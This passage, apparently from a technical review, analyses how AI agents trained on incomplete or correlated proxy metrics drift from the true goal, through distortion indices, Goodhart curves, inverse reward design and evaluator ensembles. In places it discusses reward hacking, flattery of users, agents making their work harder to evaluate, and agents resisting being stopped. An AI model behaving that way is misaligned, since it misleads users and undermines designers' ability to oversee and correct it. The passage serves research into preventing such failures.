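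Spillovers might explain these results, or training may have failed to find the behaviour that the new weights favoured. If training failed, the assumption that the agent acts *as if* it were maximising a weighted sum does not hold. Wang and Huang do not claim that agents literally maximise such a sum. They propose checking whether an agent's choices under different budgets and prices are consistent enough for some such objective to describe them, a standard test in consumer economics. They also propose estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

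However, λ may not stay constant during training. If long training pushes it to 1, the reward alone determines behaviour, and with only the floor metric the robot spends all nine hours on the floors, for a true value of 3. Adding the desk metric then raises the true value to 4.24 without reducing the time spent on the kitchen, which was already zero.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang define a *distortion index* for each dimension as its effective weight divided by its true weight. With only the floor metric, the floors have an index of 1 and the other areas have 0.5. Uncovered dimensions always share the lowest value, 1 − λ. Designers can estimate the true weights by asking experts or users, and can often calculate the reward's weights from the reward model, so they could in principle predict which dimensions an agent will neglect before they release the agent. Wang and Huang use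 the index to explain flattery. If the people who rate answers have trouble telling "correct but uncomfortable" from "incorrect but pleasing", the reward gives too much weight to pleasing the user, and the trained model puts too much effort into it.

Whether a covered dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. They instead say that it gets too much when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1, but the robot is a counterexample. If the reward weight of the floor metric is lowered to 0.8, the floors have an index of 0.9, but the robot still spends 5.56 hours on them instead of the ideal three, because the other indices are only 0.5. In this example, an area gets too much time whenever its squared index is above the average of the three squares. The index is still useful for ranking dimensions, at least when they matter equally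 and respond to effort in the same way.

Measuring the reward's weights may be harder than it sounds. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built software that includes a version of the index, and used other parts of the software to examine two public reward models. A reward model's score can be split into contributions from its internal components. Nadaf replaced components one at a time and found that those with larger contributions did not tend to have more influence on the score. The average rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing it was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. This does not refute the index, because internal components are not quality dimensions, but it suggests that designers should estimate weights by changing answers and observing how the score changes. Wang and Huang recommend this method for reward models whose internals are not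 available.

### Do more tools mean lower coverage?

Wang and Huang's fifth assumption is that an agent with T tools has at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

quality dimensions. Each tool adds a dimension (did the agent use it correctly?), and so does a fixed fraction α of the pairs of tools (did the agent pass the right output from one to the other?). If the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, coverage falls towards zero.

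For example, suppose every pair of tools interacts and the designers can build three metrics per tool. With five tools there are 15 dimensions, and 15 metrics can cover them all. With 20 tools there are 210 dimensions and 60 metrics, so the metrics cover 29% of the dimensions. With 100 tools, they cover 6%.

The crucial assumption is that α stays the same as tools are added. Wang and Huang rule out α = 0 because, they argue, an agent whose tools never interact would gain nothing from combining them. But there are cases between a constant α and α = 0. If each of 100 tools works with only four others, there are 200 interacting pairs and 300 dimensions, so three metrics per tool can cover them all. Which pattern real agents follow is an empirical question. The count also gives a rare, harmless interaction the same weight as one that could delete a customer's files.

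One way to cover the rest of the goal is to have a single judge score the agent's whole run. That score covers every dimension of quality that changes it, in proportion to how much each one does. Wang and Huang object that a single score has only one dimension and so leaves nearly all of the quality space uncontrolled, but this contradicts their own account of how agents behave. The robot with all three metrics also receives a single number each night, the sum of the metrics, and it divides its time perfectly. The better question is whether the judge's score changes when the agent passes the wrong file from one tool to another.

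Even when coverage does fall, the harm does not necessarily grow. Wang and Huang claim that it does, citing their result about uncovered dimensions, but that result shows only that some loss occurs at any partial coverage. In the robot example with many more areas to clean, the loss peaks at 5.7% of the attainable value, when a third of the areas have a metric. As coverage falls further, the loss shrinks toward zero, because a few rewarded areas take up little of the robot's night. The claim does hold if the reward's total weight grows with the number of areas, because an ever stronger reward is then concentrated on a few of them. If that total equals the total true weight, a robot with 1% coverage delivers only about a fifth of the attainable value.

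Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work, but suggest giving the same model progressively more tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that the evaluation ignores. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that beyond some level of ability an agent will start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Adding metrics might then help little, because the agent could reduce coverage faster than designers extend it.

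### When the loss has no limit

Wang and Huang's agent gives some weight to the true goal, so it usually puts some effort into the dimensions that no metric covers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers an agent that gives the true goal no weight. People care about L attributes of the world, but the agent's reward depends on only some of them. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. The agent improves its proxy in small steps until it can't improve it any further.

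If this process settles, every attribute that the reward leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and increase its proxy reward.

The harm from leaving an attribute out of the metrics depends on how low that attribute can go. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. The true value is x + y, and resources allow any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best outcome has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the agent maximises happiness alone. When beauty reaches 0, happiness is 4.25. If beauty can become negative, the agent keeps reducing it, since each reduction frees a small amount of resources for happiness. The true value is about −5.7 at a beauty of −10 and about −95.7 at −100, while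 happiness has gained less than 0.08 since beauty passed zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved exactly when such unlimited losses are unavoidable. Their condition is that, for every level of true value, the set of feasible outcomes at least that good is *compact*. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads out of the set, to outcomes that are either infeasible or not good enough. If the condition holds, optimising any increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute will eventually push the true value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails for some level, some proxy can be optimised in a way that avoids unlimited loss.

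With diminishing returns, trading one attribute for another tends to stop being worthwhile eventually, because the more of an attribute there is, the less another unit adds to the true value for the resources it uses. Without diminishing returns, the trade may stay worthwhile indefinitely. For example, if the true value is x + 2y and resources require x + y ≤ 5, moving a unit from x to y always raises the true value, so an agent that maximises y alone also maximises the true value.

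Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because the omitted attributes may have a minimum. If beauty cannot fall below zero, an agent that starts with 2 of each attribute ends with a total of 4.25, slightly more than the 4 it began with. The condition is too strong because it excludes any true value with a lower limit, even though the loss can still be large when it cannot be infinite.

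He proposes a condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible outcome with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present situation. Full optimisation of the proxy then leaves people worse off than they started. This condition is easier for a designer to think about than compactness, because it amounts to asking whether there is anything unmeasured whose loss no gains elsewhere could make up for. Like the theorem, it describes only the end of the process and doesn't show how long optimisation keeps helping before it starts to harm.

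### Holding the rest fixed, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. Their example of a recommendation system can illustrate both. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so the true value is the sum of the four levels. No level can go below zero, and the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with levels of 2, 3, 6 and 6, for a true value of 17. If the reward includes only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a true value of about 14.1.

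One remedy is to make the agent hold every unmentioned attribute fixed. Diversity and well-being then stay at 6, revenue and engagement each rise to 3.74, and the true value reaches 19.5. As long as the proxy values the mentioned attributes correctly, every gain in proxy reward is an equal gain in true value. This is difficult because the agent must detect when an unmentioned attribute changes, and the designers left these attributes out because they are hard to measure or because nobody thought of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that existing attempts instead restrict changes to the world as a whole, and that this will be hard to do robustly.

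Designers can also update the proxy at regular intervals, rewarding whichever attributes would currently add the most true value for the resources used. In the recommendation system, these are the attributes with the lowest levels, initially revenue and engagement. Once those catch up with diversity and well-being, the reward has to change. This guarantees steady improvement up to that point only if the agent moves slowly between updates and is efficient, meaning it lowers an unrewarded attribute only to raise a rewarded one. If the agent might destroy diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, improvement isn't guaranteed, and the designers' safest choice is to switch the agent off immediately.

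Combining the remedies makes the system converge on the best possible outcome if the designers always reward the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value and the agent holds the others fixed. In this case, each attribute reaches a level of 5 and the true value is 20.

Neth objects that the updating remedy assumes the original problem is already solved. To know which attributes currently matter most, designers would have to measure all of them and their effect on the true value, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest version in which designers only need to notice whether things are getting better or worse. When things get worse, they stop the agent, build a better proxy and start again. This may never reach the best outcome, and it fails if the damage is slow to appear or if the agent resists being stopped.

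Limiting how far the agent optimises is also central to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which studies a very capable agent with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is harmless, but fully optimising the proxy is catastrophic unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Restricting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The paper measures the proxy's information about the true reward in bits, so ten metrics that all reflect the same few facts about the designer's preferences would give little more protection than one.

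## How much does another metric tell us about the goal?

Suppose a camera and a dust sensor each classify rooms as clean or dirty after the robot has cleaned them. Each correctly classifies 80% of clean rooms and 80% of dirty ones, and half of all rooms are clean. A pass from the camera raises the probability that a room is clean from 50% to 80%. How much a pass from the dust sensor adds depends on whether the two devices misclassify the same rooms.

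If their mistakes are independent, both devices pass 64% of clean rooms (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of dirty ones (0.2 × 0.2). A room that passes both checks is then clean with probability

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%

If the dust sensor always copies the camera's result, its pass adds no information and the probability stays at 80%. Many pairs of metrics fall between full copying and independence. For example, if the sensor copies the camera half the time and measures independently the other half, two passes raise the probability to 86%. When independent devices give opposite results for a room, the evidence cancels out and the probability returns to 50%.

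The second device is less useful than the 94% suggests, because independent devices agree on only 68% of rooms. If the designers must label every room clean or dirty, they will correctly label 94% of the rooms where the devices agree and half of the rest. That is 80% overall, no better than with the camera alone. But they do learn which rooms are doubtful, and if a person inspects those rooms, accuracy rises to 96%. A third independent device would also help, since a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time.

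The starting probability matters too. If only one room in ten is clean, as might happen early in training, a room that passes two independent checks is only 64% likely to be clean. Training can also make the checks less independent, for instance if the robot learns to hide dirt under a rug.

### The informativeness principle

Economists have asked when an extra measurement is worth including in a contract. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries. The employer sees an outcome x, such as how long a machine runs before it breaks down, and may also see a signal y. The signal is *valuable* if a contract that uses it can make both the employer and the worker better off than any contract based on x alone.

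Holmstrom proved that a signal is valuable exactly when it provides evidence about the worker's effort, a, beyond the evidence in x. It provides none if the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Effort appears only in h, and y does not appear in h, so anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. Even a very noisy signal has some value if it breaks this condition and costs nothing to collect and use. A dust sensor that copies the camera meets the condition and is worthless, but one that has its own errors breaks it.

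A signal can be valuable even if the worker has no influence over it. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a machine can fail because of a part that the repairman maintains or because of a part outside his control. Knowing which part failed helps the employer interpret the running time, and the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the part outside his control failed. Similarly, the office robot can't affect how much dirt is on the floor at the start of the night, but collecting 40 grams from a floor that held 45 is better evidence of thorough cleaning than collecting 40 grams from a floor that held 200.

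The value of such a signal depends on how the designers use it. If they add a fixed number of points for each gram of initial dirt, every policy gains the same amount on average, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. They would have to use it another way, perhaps by scoring the share of the dirt that the robot removed. Holmstrom remarks that an informative signal may not help if the employer considers only a limited class of contracts, such as linear ones. A weighted sum of metrics is restricted in the same way.

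The principle depends on two assumptions that often fail for trained agents. The first is that the worker dislikes risk, so a better signal helps by letting the employer reward effort while leaving less of the worker's pay to luck. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises average reward regardless of how much that reward varies. Noise in the reward still matters because it increases the number of training samples needed.

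The proof also assumes that the employer only needs to deter the worker from trying slightly less hard. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) drop this assumption in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*. In their example, an employee can invest in a sensible project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a speculative project of personal interest. Hours in the office are evidence about shirking, but they are useless if the employee is mainly tempted by the speculative project, because the employee would come to the office for that too.

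Reward hacking often involves doing the wrong thing rather than doing too little, so a metric that detects low effort can miss it. A log of how long a robot vacuum's motor ran might reveal a robot that cleans too little, but not one that keeps emptying its bin onto the floor and collecting the same dirt again. Chaigneau and colleagues therefore require a signal to help distinguish the desired action from every alternative. In their model, which has finitely many actions and outcomes, such a signal has value except in rare coincidences, provided that the employer needs to offer incentives.

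### When the agent can shape the measurements

Holmstrom's worker chooses only how hard to work and can't change how that effort affects the measurements, so a high reading is reliable evidence of effort. Economists have since analysed an agent who can finely adjust the joint distribution of all the performance measures, including those that the contract cannot use.

In this case, an additional measure is valuable if it improves inferences about the outcome the employer wants. Evidence about the agent's action no longer has value in itself. If the contract can reward the desired outcome directly, additional measures have no value.

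In the cleaning robot example, more logged motor hours mean more cleaning if the robot can only clean more or clean less. But if it can also run the motor while parked in a corner, rewarding motor hours can increase them without making the floor any cleaner. A floor inspection would still be worth adding, because its result depends on the outcome the owner wants.

A strong optimiser is closer to this second kind of agent. Training changes the probability of every answer a language model might give, so it can also change which scores occur together. In essays that people write, length may be a sign of careful thought, but a trained model can write long essays without careful thought. At the start of training, length may still be a sign of careful thought, and Holmstrom's principle is then the better guide.

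Neither model fits exactly, because no real agent fully controls its measurements and designers can seldom measure the outcome they want. Designers can still use the revised principle to test a proposed metric by asking whether its score would change their estimate of the outcome if the agent were already skilled at raising it.

### Treating a reward as evidence

Metrics are evidence about what an agent did and also about what the designers want, because somebody chose them for a reason. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should use the reward its designer wrote, and the circumstances in which the designer wrote it, as clues to the true reward.

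Their example is a robot that must reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer tests it on maps of grass and dirt, then deploys it on a map that also contains lava. The reward doesn't account for lava, so a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive straight through it.

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour *in the training environment*. Let w be the list of weights that the true reward gives to features such as grass and lava. Let φ be the average amount of each feature that a robot encounters when it follows the proxy in training. The probability that the designer would choose this proxy is then proportional to

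exp(β × w·φ)

where w·φ is the true value of the resulting behaviour, and β is higher for more reliable designers. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. No robot meets lava in training, so the lava entry in φ is zero whatever the proxy, and the proxy provides no evidence about the weight of lava. The robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

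That uncertainty affects behaviour only if the robot plans cautiously, because maximising the average reward over the candidates is the same as maximising a single reward with average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw a sample of candidate rewards and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

In one test, two sensors always agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which sensor A read as the target and sensor B read as grass. A reward based on either sensor would therefore have produced the same behaviour in training. As a simplified illustration, suppose one candidate reward gives 1 point for a target reading from sensor A, another gives 1 point for a target reading from sensor B, and a third gives half a point for each. A real target earns 1 point under all three. A lava cell earns 1, 0 and 0.5, so a robot that compares options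 by their worst score goes to the real target. Sensor B's disagreement with sensor A shows that the lava cell is unusual, even though sensor B seemed to add nothing before deployment.

The cautious robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than one that took the reward literally. It also avoided lava when the designers had no lava detector and the robot saw only 50 raw measurements per cell. All methods did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to find a linear reward on the raw measurements that explained behaviour planned from the classifier's output, which is not a linear function of those measurements.

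Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Their method needs at least one candidate reward to be approximately correct, and it must solve planning problems during inference, which was feasible on these small maps. Their simple model of designers' errors does not allow for systematic mistakes, so if a designer consistently undervalues safety, the robot will treat this as the designer's preference.

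### One reward for each environment

If a reward is evidence about the goal in one environment, a designer can provide more evidence by writing rewards for several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) compares this approach, called *independent* design, with *joint* design, in which a person looks for one reward that works in every training environment. In independent design, the person writes a separate reward for each environment, and an algorithm based on inverse reward design infers a common true reward from these rewards.

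Different environments can put different bounds on the trade-off between dirt collected and time spent. Suppose that in one office, under the designer's reward, the robot takes a ten-minute detour to collect 4 grams of dirt. In another, it skips 5 grams that would take thirty minutes to reach. If the designer made no mistake in either office, a gram is worth at least 2.5 minutes and at most 6. The algorithm can narrow the exchange rate to this range even if neither reward contains the right rate.

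In a user study, participants used sliders to adjust reward weights for small grid worlds. Independent design led to lower *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour (F(1,30) = 10.32, p < .01), and took less time (F(1,30) = 4.61, p = .04). An F value compares the difference between methods with the background variation, so it measures how clear the difference is, not how large. Participants also rated independent design easier, at 5.49 on average against 2.35.

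Applying inverse reward design to the jointly designed reward reduced its regret, but independent design still did better (F(1,30) = 15.33, p < .001), so the inference algorithm does not explain all of the advantage. These were simple problems, however, and separate rewards add less evidence when the designer has the same misconception in every environment, as with the dust sensor that copies the camera.

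### When proxies conflict

Bayes' rule combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, which can give badly wrong results when one source assigns high probability to a wrong answer. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. In the example, one algorithm interprets her words and gives toast a probability of 94.9%, pasta 5% and cake 0.1%, while another studies her choices and gives cake 94.9%, pasta 5% and toast 0.1%. If all three were equally likely beforehand, multiplying the probabilities raises pasta from 5% to 57%, making it the most likely of the three.

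Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the agent become less certain, so that it keeps its options open and asks questions. They set out four properties that a probability distribution over possible true rewards should have when it combines two conflicting ones:

- **It allows for errors in individual features.** Each reward may have some wrong weights, so the distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other.
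- **It includes intermediate trade-offs.** An assistant must book Alice a flight. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two or $9 for one. One reward cares mostly about money and the other mostly about time. Some compromise between them favours each of the middle flights, so the assistant should consider all four before asking her.
- **It is informative about behaviour.** If both rewards make a robot use soap when it washes dishes, so should the rewards in the distribution.
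- **It is balanced.** The behaviours that the two original rewards produce should be about equally common, even if one reward uses much larger numbers.

*Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD) combines the behaviour that the rewards produce. It draws a random fraction b and simulates a set of runs. In each run, the agent follows one reward with probability b and the other with probability 1 − b. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm then finds a single reward that would reproduce the average behaviour, which becomes one sample from the distribution. Repeating the process with new fractions produces more samples.

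Every sampled reward therefore leads to behaviour that is, on average, a mixture of the two original behaviours, so an agent acting on any sample earns at least as much true reward as it would by following the worse of the two original rewards. A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates agents whose rewards combine weights from both sources. This makes it more robust to errors in individual features, but the guarantee no longer holds.

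| Method | Allows for errors in individual features | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Preserves agreement between the rewards | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | No | No | Only if they produce the same behaviour overall | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes, for each feature | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if every combination of weights produces the same behaviour | Yes |

Adding two rewards can produce behaviour that neither would produce alone. For example, a cleaning robot might have one route that scores 10 for floors and 0 for desks, and another that scores 0 for floors and 10 for desks, both with the fire door shut. A third route scores 8 for each but leaves the door open. A robot following either metric alone keeps the door shut, while one following the sum leaves it open. MIRD would never choose the third route. This helps if the door should stay shut, but otherwise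 it sacrifices reward, because mixing the first two routes gives an average total of 10, compared with 16 for the third.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it cannot undo any step. One reward gives 3 points for cake and 1 for pasta, and the other gives 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. The agent avoids actions that would prevent it from satisfying a likely reward later.

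With MIRD, the agent makes dough, because both rewards favour something made from dough. With MIRD-IF, it leaves the flour alone, because the 3 points for cake and the 3 for toast might both be errors, which would make pasta the best choice. Whether making dough is right depends on how much the designers trust the original rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count each choice as correct in a different test, so no method could pass both tests.

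Two metrics may agree because each independently captures what the designers want, or because they share a flaw. An agent should act on the agreement in the first case, but doing so in the second repeats the flaw. This is the trade-off between informativeness and conservatism. Designers cannot tell which case applies from the rewards alone, so they also need to know how they obtained those rewards.

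In another test, one reward gave 1 point for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 points for cake. Adding the two rewards always led the agent to make toast. The larger reward was least likely to determine the agent's choice under MIRD and MIRD-IF, although the agent sometimes did nothing under these methods. The kitchen is a toy problem with known rules, and MIRD must run a full inverse reinforcement learning procedure for every sample. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also did not test how well the resulting distributions help an agent choose which questions to ask.

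### Many cheap judgements and a few expert ones

A designer may have thousands of inexpensive judgements but only a few from experts. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) ask when the inexpensive judgements reduce the number of expert ones needed to train a language model. In their example, there is plenty of data on the preferences of student doctors but little on those of an experienced doctor.

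Even unlimited student data can teach a model only to act like a student, so some expert data is necessary. Mixing the two sets doesn't solve the problem, because the students' judgements outnumber the expert's. Zhu and colleagues instead prove that student data helps if four conditions hold:

- **The same distinctions.** The student gives two patients the same advice exactly when the expert does, although the student's advice may differ from the expert's.
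- **A wide enough range.** Any advice that the expert gives is advice that the student gives to somebody. (Strictly, "advice" here means a probability distribution over possible answers.)
- **A compact description.** A short list of D numbers is enough to describe any of this advice.
- **No sudden jumps.** If the student gives two patients similar advice, the expert's advice to them does not differ too much.

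Under these conditions, the expert's policy is the student's policy with a small adapter in the middle. Training first uses the student data to teach the model how to turn a question into D numbers and those numbers into an answer. It then freezes both parts and uses the expert data to teach the model only which numbers to replace with which.

The number of expert comparisons that guarantees an error below ε grows roughly as

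(C√D / ε)ᴰ

where C combines several constants. Without student data, the formula has the same form, but a much larger number D′, the dimension of a general-purpose representation of the questions, replaces D. Since this number is in the exponent, the difference can be enormous.

The formula shows how the requirement grows, but it is useless for planning a budget because it gives more than 10¹⁶ expert comparisons for D = 5, an error of 0.1 and the simplest values for the other constants. Both formulas give numbers that are sufficient but may not be necessary, so comparing them does not prove that a learner without student data needs more. The calculation assumes that the first stage has learned its parts perfectly, and the 2024 version of the paper includes no experiments.

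A student can meet the conditions without being right often. If the student gives each group of patients the advice meant for another group, the conditions can still hold, because the adapter can reassign the advice. Similarly, a yes/no metric that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, once a few expert labels show that its answers are reversed.

A student who misses a distinction causes more serious trouble. Zhu and colleagues describe a morning headache as a possible sign of a tumour. If untrained raters treat it like any other headache, the first stage may give patients with morning headaches the same D numbers as patients with ordinary ones. The adapter then has to give both groups the same advice, and expert data can't separate them unless the designers retrain the frozen parts.

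The other conditions have different effects when they fail. If the expert gives advice that the student never gives, the model may not have learned to produce it. If the expert's advice changes abruptly where the student's barely changes, the adapter is harder to learn and needs more expert data. Zhu and colleagues expect the last condition to fail for crowdsourced preferences and for raters who deliberately mislead. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so proxy data might still help when one fails, though this isn't guaranteed.

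Experiments with a different method also support starting from a flawed proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that correcting a proxy with human preferences took less preference data than learning a reward from scratch. Policies trained on the corrected rewards outperformed the reference policy in every environment. In a glucose-monitoring task, however, the original proxy penalised the policies that were best for patients because those policies cost more, which violated one of the method's assumptions.

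### Combining a flawed reward with a flawed teacher

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combines a proxy reward with corrections from a teacher who also makes mistakes. The teacher watches a short stretch of the agent's behaviour and may name a better action for one step. The agent first learns to imitate these corrections, then trains on the proxy reward while continuing to imitate them. Jiang and colleagues expect the reward and the teacher to be wrong in different situations, so that each can make up for the other's errors.

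They tested the method on Atari video games, with corrections for at most 1% of the agent's steps. These are some of the average scores with the larger set of corrections:

| Game | Proxy reward alone | Imitating corrections alone | Both | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2.0 | 21.4 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Seaquest | 707 | 758 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |

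The combination helped a lot in Boxing and Seaquest, but in Alien it did no better than imitation alone. With fewer corrections, the combination's score in Hero fell to 17,863, below the score with the proxy alone, though results varied enough between runs that this could be chance.

These results are weaker evidence about informativeness than they seem. The Atari teachers were simulated, and Jiang and colleagues had trained them on the same simplified game scores that served as the proxy reward. The teachers' corrections therefore passed on what a more experienced agent had learned from that reward and added little independent evidence about the goal. They mainly improved the learning signal.

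A small study with human teachers is closer to the case where two sources have different flaws. In a driving simulator, the proxy reward only penalised crashes, and a person supplied 500 corrections that favoured fast driving and overtaking. The agent trained on both averaged a speed of 29.0 and crashed in 22% of episodes, while an agent that only imitated the corrections averaged 27.9 and crashed in 41%. The penalty added information that the agent had not learned from the corrections, which conveyed a driving style the penalty did not describe. Jiang and colleagues leave open which assumptions about the two sources' errors would guarantee such a benefit.

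## Does averaging several imperfect rewards hold up under strong optimisation?

Averaging is the simplest way to use several imperfect metrics. When their errors are independent, as with the camera and the dust sensor, the errors partly cancel. But training reinforces behaviour that scores well, which tends to include behaviour that exploits the remaining errors, so an average that looks accurate before training may not stay accurate.

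### The error that metrics share

Put all the metrics on the same scale, and call the difference between a metric's score and the true reward its *error*. Suppose there are m metrics, their errors all have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Adding metrics shrinks only the second term. If ρ is 0.5, averaging two metrics reduces the variance to 75% of its original value, four reduce it to 62.5% and ten to 55%, but adding more never reduces it below 50%. If ρ is 0, ten metrics reduce the variance to 10%. If ρ is 1, every extra metric is a copy, so the variance stays the same.

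Afrin and Shihab (2026) express this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* as an effective number of judges, m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), which is how many independent judges would give an equally accurate average. When ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 1.8 for ten judges and just under two for a thousand.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging result. It proves that when a language model trains on the average of n reward models, its true reward approaches what a perfect reward would have produced. The gap shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/2), so using four times as many reward models halves it. The paper describes its assumptions as mild, but this kind of convergence generally requires the averaged error to disappear as n grows, which doesn't happen when ρ is fixed and positive.

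Disagreement between metrics reflects only the error they do not share, so designers cannot use it to detect shared error. The expected size of the disagreement is proportional to 1 − ρ. If four judges all give an extra point to answers with bullet points, they agree about that point, and averaging preserves all of it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal such an error, because the scores would be identical if bullet points really did make answers one point better.

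Detecting shared error therefore takes an outside measurement of quality, such as an expert's verdict. If that measurement is noisy, designers subtract the same noise from every judge's score, and it looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measurements whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Designers calculate the judges' errors relative to each measurement and then take the covariance between the two sets, which cancels the noise. Afrin and Shihab consider this most credible when the measurements work in different ways, as an exact checker and a separate judge do.

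### Searching harder

In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n means a harder search. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on how much the average score is expected to overstate the quality of the chosen answer. Leaving aside any amount that the judges add to every answer to the same prompt, the limit is

√(2v ln n)

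where v is the variance of the averaged error. It assumes that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer.

Halving v has the same effect on this limit as replacing n with its square root. Averaging infinitely many judges with ρ = 0.5 halves the variance v, so using that average to choose among 10,000 answers has the same limit as using a single judge to choose among 100. When judges share errors, a larger search therefore soon cancels the benefit of averaging.

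However, the averaged reward can overstate quality while quality still improves. Suppose quality and the averaged error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of the extra score from selection is then real improvement, however many answers are sampled. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises the expected quality of the chosen answer from 1.8 to 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Since more search still helps under these assumptions, they can't explain a fall in true reward.

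### Why true reward can rise and then fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues treat rewards and visit counts as vectors, with one number for each combination of state and action. They measure the difference between two rewards as the angle between their vectors, after removing any part that cannot affect how the rewards rank policies. An angle of zero means both rewards rank all policies identically.

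The visit counts that the environment allows form a solid shape with flat faces. Training moves the policy through this shape in roughly the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90° and the policy starts inside the shape, true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can go no further in that direction, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

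As a simplified example, suppose a robot has three hours to clean. A rug takes two hours and a mat takes one, and the robot can clean part of either. The owner cares only about rugs, but the proxy gives one point for each rug or mat, which puts it at 45° to the true reward. Starting from nothing, the robot raises its score most directly by increasing both activities equally, and it runs out of time at one rug and one mat. It can then raise its score only by giving up half a rug for each extra mat. As it does so, the proxy rises from 2 to 3 while the number of clean rugs falls from 1 to 0.

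Now suppose the designers average several metrics, each of which pays a point for a rug and a point for one irrelevant chore that takes an hour. Each error is then as long as the true reward vector and at right angles to it. If every metric pays for a different chore, the errors are also at right angles to each other and partly cancel. More generally, if ρ is the cosine of the angle between each pair of errors, the angle θ between the averaged proxy and the true reward satisfies

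tan θ = √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

which is the square root of the factor in the variance formula.

| Metrics averaged | Separate errors (ρ = 0) | Half-shared errors (ρ = 0.5) | Fully shared errors (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 45° | 45° |
| 2 | 35° | 41° | 45° |
| 4 | 27° | 38° | 45° |
| 10 | 18° | 37° | 45° |
| No limit | 0° | 35° | 45° |

With two separate errors, the average reward is one point for a rug and half a point for each chore. An hour on any of them earns half a point, so the robot has no reason to give up its one clean rug. With four separate errors, a chore earns a quarter of a point per hour, and the robot ends up spending all its time on rugs and cleans one and a half. If all four metrics reward mats, averaging has no effect and the robot again ends with no clean rugs.

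Suppose the errors are half shared, so that each metric gives 0.71 points for a mat and 0.71 for a chore that no other metric rewards. Averaging shrinks the reward for the separate chores but leaves mats at 0.71 points per hour, which is more than the 0.5 for rugs. The robot ends with no clean rugs, however many metrics the designers average. As metrics are added, the angle approaches 35°, the same as with two separate errors, where the robot ended with one clean rug. A smaller angle makes a fall in true reward less likely, but the result also depends on which behaviour the remaining error rewards.

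### Stopping before the fall

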